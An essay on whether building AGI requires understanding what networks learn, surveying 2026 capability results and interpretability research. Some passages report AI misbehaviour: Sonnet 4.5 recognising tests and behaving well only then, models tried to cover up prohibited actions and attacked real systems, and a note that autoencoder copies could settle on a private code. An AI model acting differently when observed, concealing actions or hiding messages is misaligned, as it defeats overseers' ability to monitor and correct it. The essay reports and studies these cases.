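AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could change how much progress depends on understanding models rather than on trial and error. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell much about how AI was helping.

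Google DeepMind, by contrast, had said in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually strong result from one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and investment. But the next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two companies may be in different positions or measuring different things.

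Neither assessment settles whether AI makes progress by understanding networks or by trying more ideas. Suppose one idea in 200 improves a model. A team that tests ten ideas a week will find an improvement about every 20 weeks. It would find one every week if AI agents let it test 200 ideas a week, or if it still tested ten but a better theory raised the success rate to one in ten. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need to know how many experiments failed.

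The clearest published example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), looks more like search. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. The system made one important operation in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The language models' proposals drew on extensive knowledge of programming and were far better than random changes, but AlphaEvolve did not need an account of what Gemini had learned.

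A company can search through thousands of changes to a short program, but it can't afford to train a large frontier model to test each one. AI systems doing this research might therefore have more reason to find out why a model fails before they try to improve it, and they could examine far more of its internals than people can. If they succeeded, the builders of an AGI might understand it even though no person did. Anyone using the in-principle reading would have to decide whether an AI's understanding counts.

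## How far capability and understanding had come by late 2026

The simplest way to test whether AGI requires understanding what neural networks learn is to check whether anyone has built AGI without that understanding. As of late 2026, the answer depends on how general the best systems were and how well their developers understood them when they built them.

### What the best systems could do

The most dramatic change was in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, under the usual assumptions about which problems are hard. Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction. Her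 assessment counts against Deutsch's view that trained networks only recombine what people have already written. In November people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples made up a smaller share of the AI results than of human ones, so the systems could do more than find counterexamples. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level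 problems. The best score in July 2025 had been about 5%. Models also often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning. It puts a system into small games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so some of the perfect score came from the adapted one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

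Kelly and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses instead. *Humanity's First Exam* contains 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would also get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86). Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide a model's worst performance by measuring its best.

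Continual learning is probably a bigger gap. Developers generally freeze a model's weights before they release it, so the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software saves notes and puts them back into its prompt. An employee with the same limitation would have to read notes every morning to find out what the job was. That might work surprisingly well if the notes were good enough, but it is a different ability from learning the job.

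### Whether any of them is an AGI

The answer depends heavily on the definition.

| Definition | Evidence by late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI": equals the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Far above the median in mathematics and programming, and nearly always right on easy questions | Probably |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult on all ten broad abilities | No lasting memory of new experience, unreliable vision | No |
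| ARC Prize: learns new skills as efficiently as people | 70% to 79% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, 100% on an adapted one | Close on this test, unclear in general |

The first verdict is only "probably" because nobody has published results comparing AI with a fair sample of skilled adults across a full range of cognitive tasks. Still, Morris and colleagues ask for most tasks, not all, and they rated the ChatGPT of 2023 only one level lower, as "Emerging AGI". Three years of progress were probably enough to reach the next level.

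In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a good case that AGI had arrived even before most of these results. They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. They also pointed out that people judge one another's intelligence by what they do, without looking inside anyone's head. OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought that GPT-6 Astra could qualify as AGI.

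The best argument on the other side is that an average can hide a missing ability. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57% overall but 0% for storing long-term memories. They regard a very long prompt as a way to disguise that gap. A person who could prove famous theorems but never form a new memory would be brilliant and severely disabled. Chen and colleagues could reply that such a person would still be generally intelligent, which seems right, but an employer would have good reason to call the person's abilities incomplete.

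Forecasters have mostly used a much higher standard. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. The institute collected these answers in April and May, before the run of mathematical results, so they may already be too cautious. A system could meet the other definitions of AGI long before it met this one.

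### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

Understanding had also advanced by late 2026, though mostly for older systems. In the most optimistic account, an essay published in October, Cammarata attacks the theory of superposition, which holds that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because those concepts don't interfere with each other. If the theory is true, researchers learn almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a neuron, and they need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts before studying them.

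Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, described a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 where a car detector seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit that would be evidence of superposition.

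Cammarata's better evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added architectural changes that other researchers had since designed to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition implies that a small network should mix unrelated concepts, but the small versions had broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

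Cammarata also tracked how neurons changed during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was a small extension of the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things. He calls this recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. It explains why concepts share a neuron, although it does not make the arrangement a good one. Kumar and colleagues would also expect to find roughly this kind of neuron, which responds to both a pair of letters and a phrase because of the order in which it learned them.

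Cammarata's estimates of how many neurons can be interpreted in language models are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023 Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He and his colleagues have now studied Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Because a neuron can do different things when its output is positive and when it is negative, they treat each sign as a separate "pole". They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

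Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the exact number depends on where researchers draw the line between one job and several. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some responses appeared unrelated because of a fault in the tools. The tool looked only at the preceding words, so it missed that the Titanic neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

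If he is right, understanding followed capability. Engineers changed architectures to make networks learn better, and unintentionally made them more readable. Google introduced InceptionV1 in 2014, twelve years before Cammarata felt he mostly understood a version of it. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B in April 2025, about 18 months before his audit.

### Tests of the neuron descriptions

In November, Cammarata's colleagues tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), using a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's error rose by just 2.9%. Most of the neurons they kept had a single role, or one role that mattered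 far more than any other.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each neuron. A second model, which saw only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and could estimate the neuron's activity token by token. Removing a neuron damages the original model's predictions, and substituting these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

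That last result would be very hard to get from a wrong description. But the descriptions work best when a neuron is highly active, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) give some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, and an existing automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

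*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep for each token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

The larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons, but about twenty times as many at once. If ten words were enough to describe a neuron, describing all the neurons that the 27-billion-parameter model needs to predict a single token would take nearly 2.9 million words. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched an expert that handles every token. Counting that expert's neurons, they kept about 18% of the total.

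### Whether naming neurons explains a network

A list of parts is useful, but most of the explanation lies in how they combine. In the small if-then-else network, for example, a label for h1 would not have shown that h1 holds the output down. Tigges and colleagues go beyond labels by tracing how neurons affect one another in particular cases, but they have not given a complete account of how the model plans a program or proves a theorem.

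Neurons of this kind are also only one part of a transformer. Goodfire has done more than any other company to promote neurons, but its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need different tools for the attention layers and for the residual stream, the shared list of activations that each layer reads and adds to.

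testingthewaters recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped reverse-engineering would help people anticipate safety problems, including those of models not yet built. But descriptions based on ordinary text may do poorly at predicting behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role related to tornadoes. A role that rare is easy to miss, and a dangerous one might be rarer still. Outsiders also cannot check whether the results hold for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because their weights are private.

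On this evidence, researchers can interpret many parts of some large models, far more than they could in 2023. They can explain particular behaviours by tracing those parts, but they cannot explain a whole model.

### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders skip the parts and describe a model's internal state directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, begin with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. As Anthropic explains, nobody can directly check whether a description is right, because nobody knows what the activations encode, so the training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.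 The measure of success is

share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the rebuilt versions lie at an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the description accounts for 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%, of the variation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text, after which the descriptions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variation. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

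This measure doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle settle on a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the early training on summaries, together with a penalty for drifting too far from normal writing, kept the text readable. To test whether it was also accurate, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and pushed the model's activity in the direction of the difference. The model then ended the couplet with a mouse-related rhyme about half the time.

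The method also helped the team find a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model suspected the user was not a native English speaker, which led the team to training examples whose questions had been translated into English but whose answers had not. In other cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so.

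But the descriptions are often wrong in detail. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. The researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens, which helps, but a false theme would be harder to catch than a wrong name. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the describing model can hallucinate the thoughts that people are trying to monitor. Even an accurate description would cover only what a model represents at one moment, not how it arrived at that representation.

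### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem and some worse ones.

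Suppose a researcher checks 240 measurements of a network's activity for a link with whether film reviews are positive, and accepts any link that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Even if the network has learned nothing, about 12 measurements will pass. The paper shows this kind of result in BERT after replacing all its weights with random values. A probe of the randomized network also did better than chance at telling positive sentences from negative ones. This can happen because random weights do not erase the words, and a probe can learn that some words are more common in positive reviews. A successful probe therefore does not show that training taught the network anything about sentiment.

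Correcting for the number of tests removes the first problem, but other errors remain because several explanations may fit the same network equally well. For example, if either of two pathways is enough to produce a behaviour, a researcher who removes one sees no change and may wrongly conclude that the pathway did nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every method on a randomised copy of the network as well, but calls this a low bar. It argues that researchers should also treat explanations as estimates, state how uncertain they are, and check whether the data could support a different explanation.

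These warnings affect some of Goodfire's evidence more than the rest. A neuron with random weights may still respond to a few particular words, so a description could predict its activity fairly well. An untrained network would find it much harder to pass the repair test, because removing a neuron from a network that can't predict anything leaves almost no damage to repair. The estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job is more vulnerable to them, because it depends on judging which examples belong together, and people and language models are good at finding a theme in a list of examples.

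### Why two laboratories gave up on complete explanations

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made towards reverse-engineering whole networks. Existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use other software. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed a model's activity with substantial errors, which showed no sign of going away. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts take over, which makes the results of experiments harder to interpret. Networks designed to be interpretable looked too expensive to build at the frontier.

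Nanda's team had also seen a crude method succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one that suggested a test and one that did not, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. Nanda concluded that researchers should choose a task they can measure, try the simplest method first, and add complexity only if it fails. His team does not rule out complete explanations, given enough time and money.

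Anthropic's team changed direction a year later, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey writes that Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, so people increasingly needed to know what a model was representing when it acted. The team now prefers work that could help within 6 to 18 months, though it still does basic research at several levels of detail. Tools that turn activations into text are practical enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring, but not reliable enough to be its main defence.

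Neither decision refutes Cammarata. Superposition was one of the obstacles that Google DeepMind listed, and if he is right, it may have been less of an obstacle than the team thought. The others would remain, since a researcher who could read every neuron would still have to follow an agent through thousands of steps while outside software changed what it saw. Anthropic's reasons also concern urgency more than impossibility. But two of the best-equipped teams stopped making complete explanation their main goal while their own companies' models were improving quickly. That would have been a strange choice if either company thought its progress depended on complete explanation.

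### What the record means for the claim

If a 2026 system meets Morris and colleagues' definition of Competent AGI, then the claim that AGI in principle requires understanding what a network learns is false, because someone has built an AGI without first having that understanding. Counting knowledge of the architecture and training method as understanding would make the claim true but trivial. The claim's supporters would do better to reject the definition and argue that a system without lasting memory is not general.

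Under stricter definitions of AGI, the practical reading remains possible but is less plausible than it was a year earlier. The prediction that present methods would stall on unfamiliar games looked right in March 2026 and wrong by November. A stall now seems most likely in continual learning, followed by reliable perception. The practical reading would also need evidence that overcoming such a stall requires knowledge of representations.

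No published account of the leading models seems to describe a gain in capability that depended on understanding what the network had learned. The nearest cases are repairs, such as correcting the faulty data behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers, but a search for mismatched languages in the training data might also have found that fault. Steering Sonnet 4.5 restored a safety test but did not make the model more capable. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so there could be examples unknown to outsiders. At least one company is interested in this kind of research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive paid particular attention to Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.
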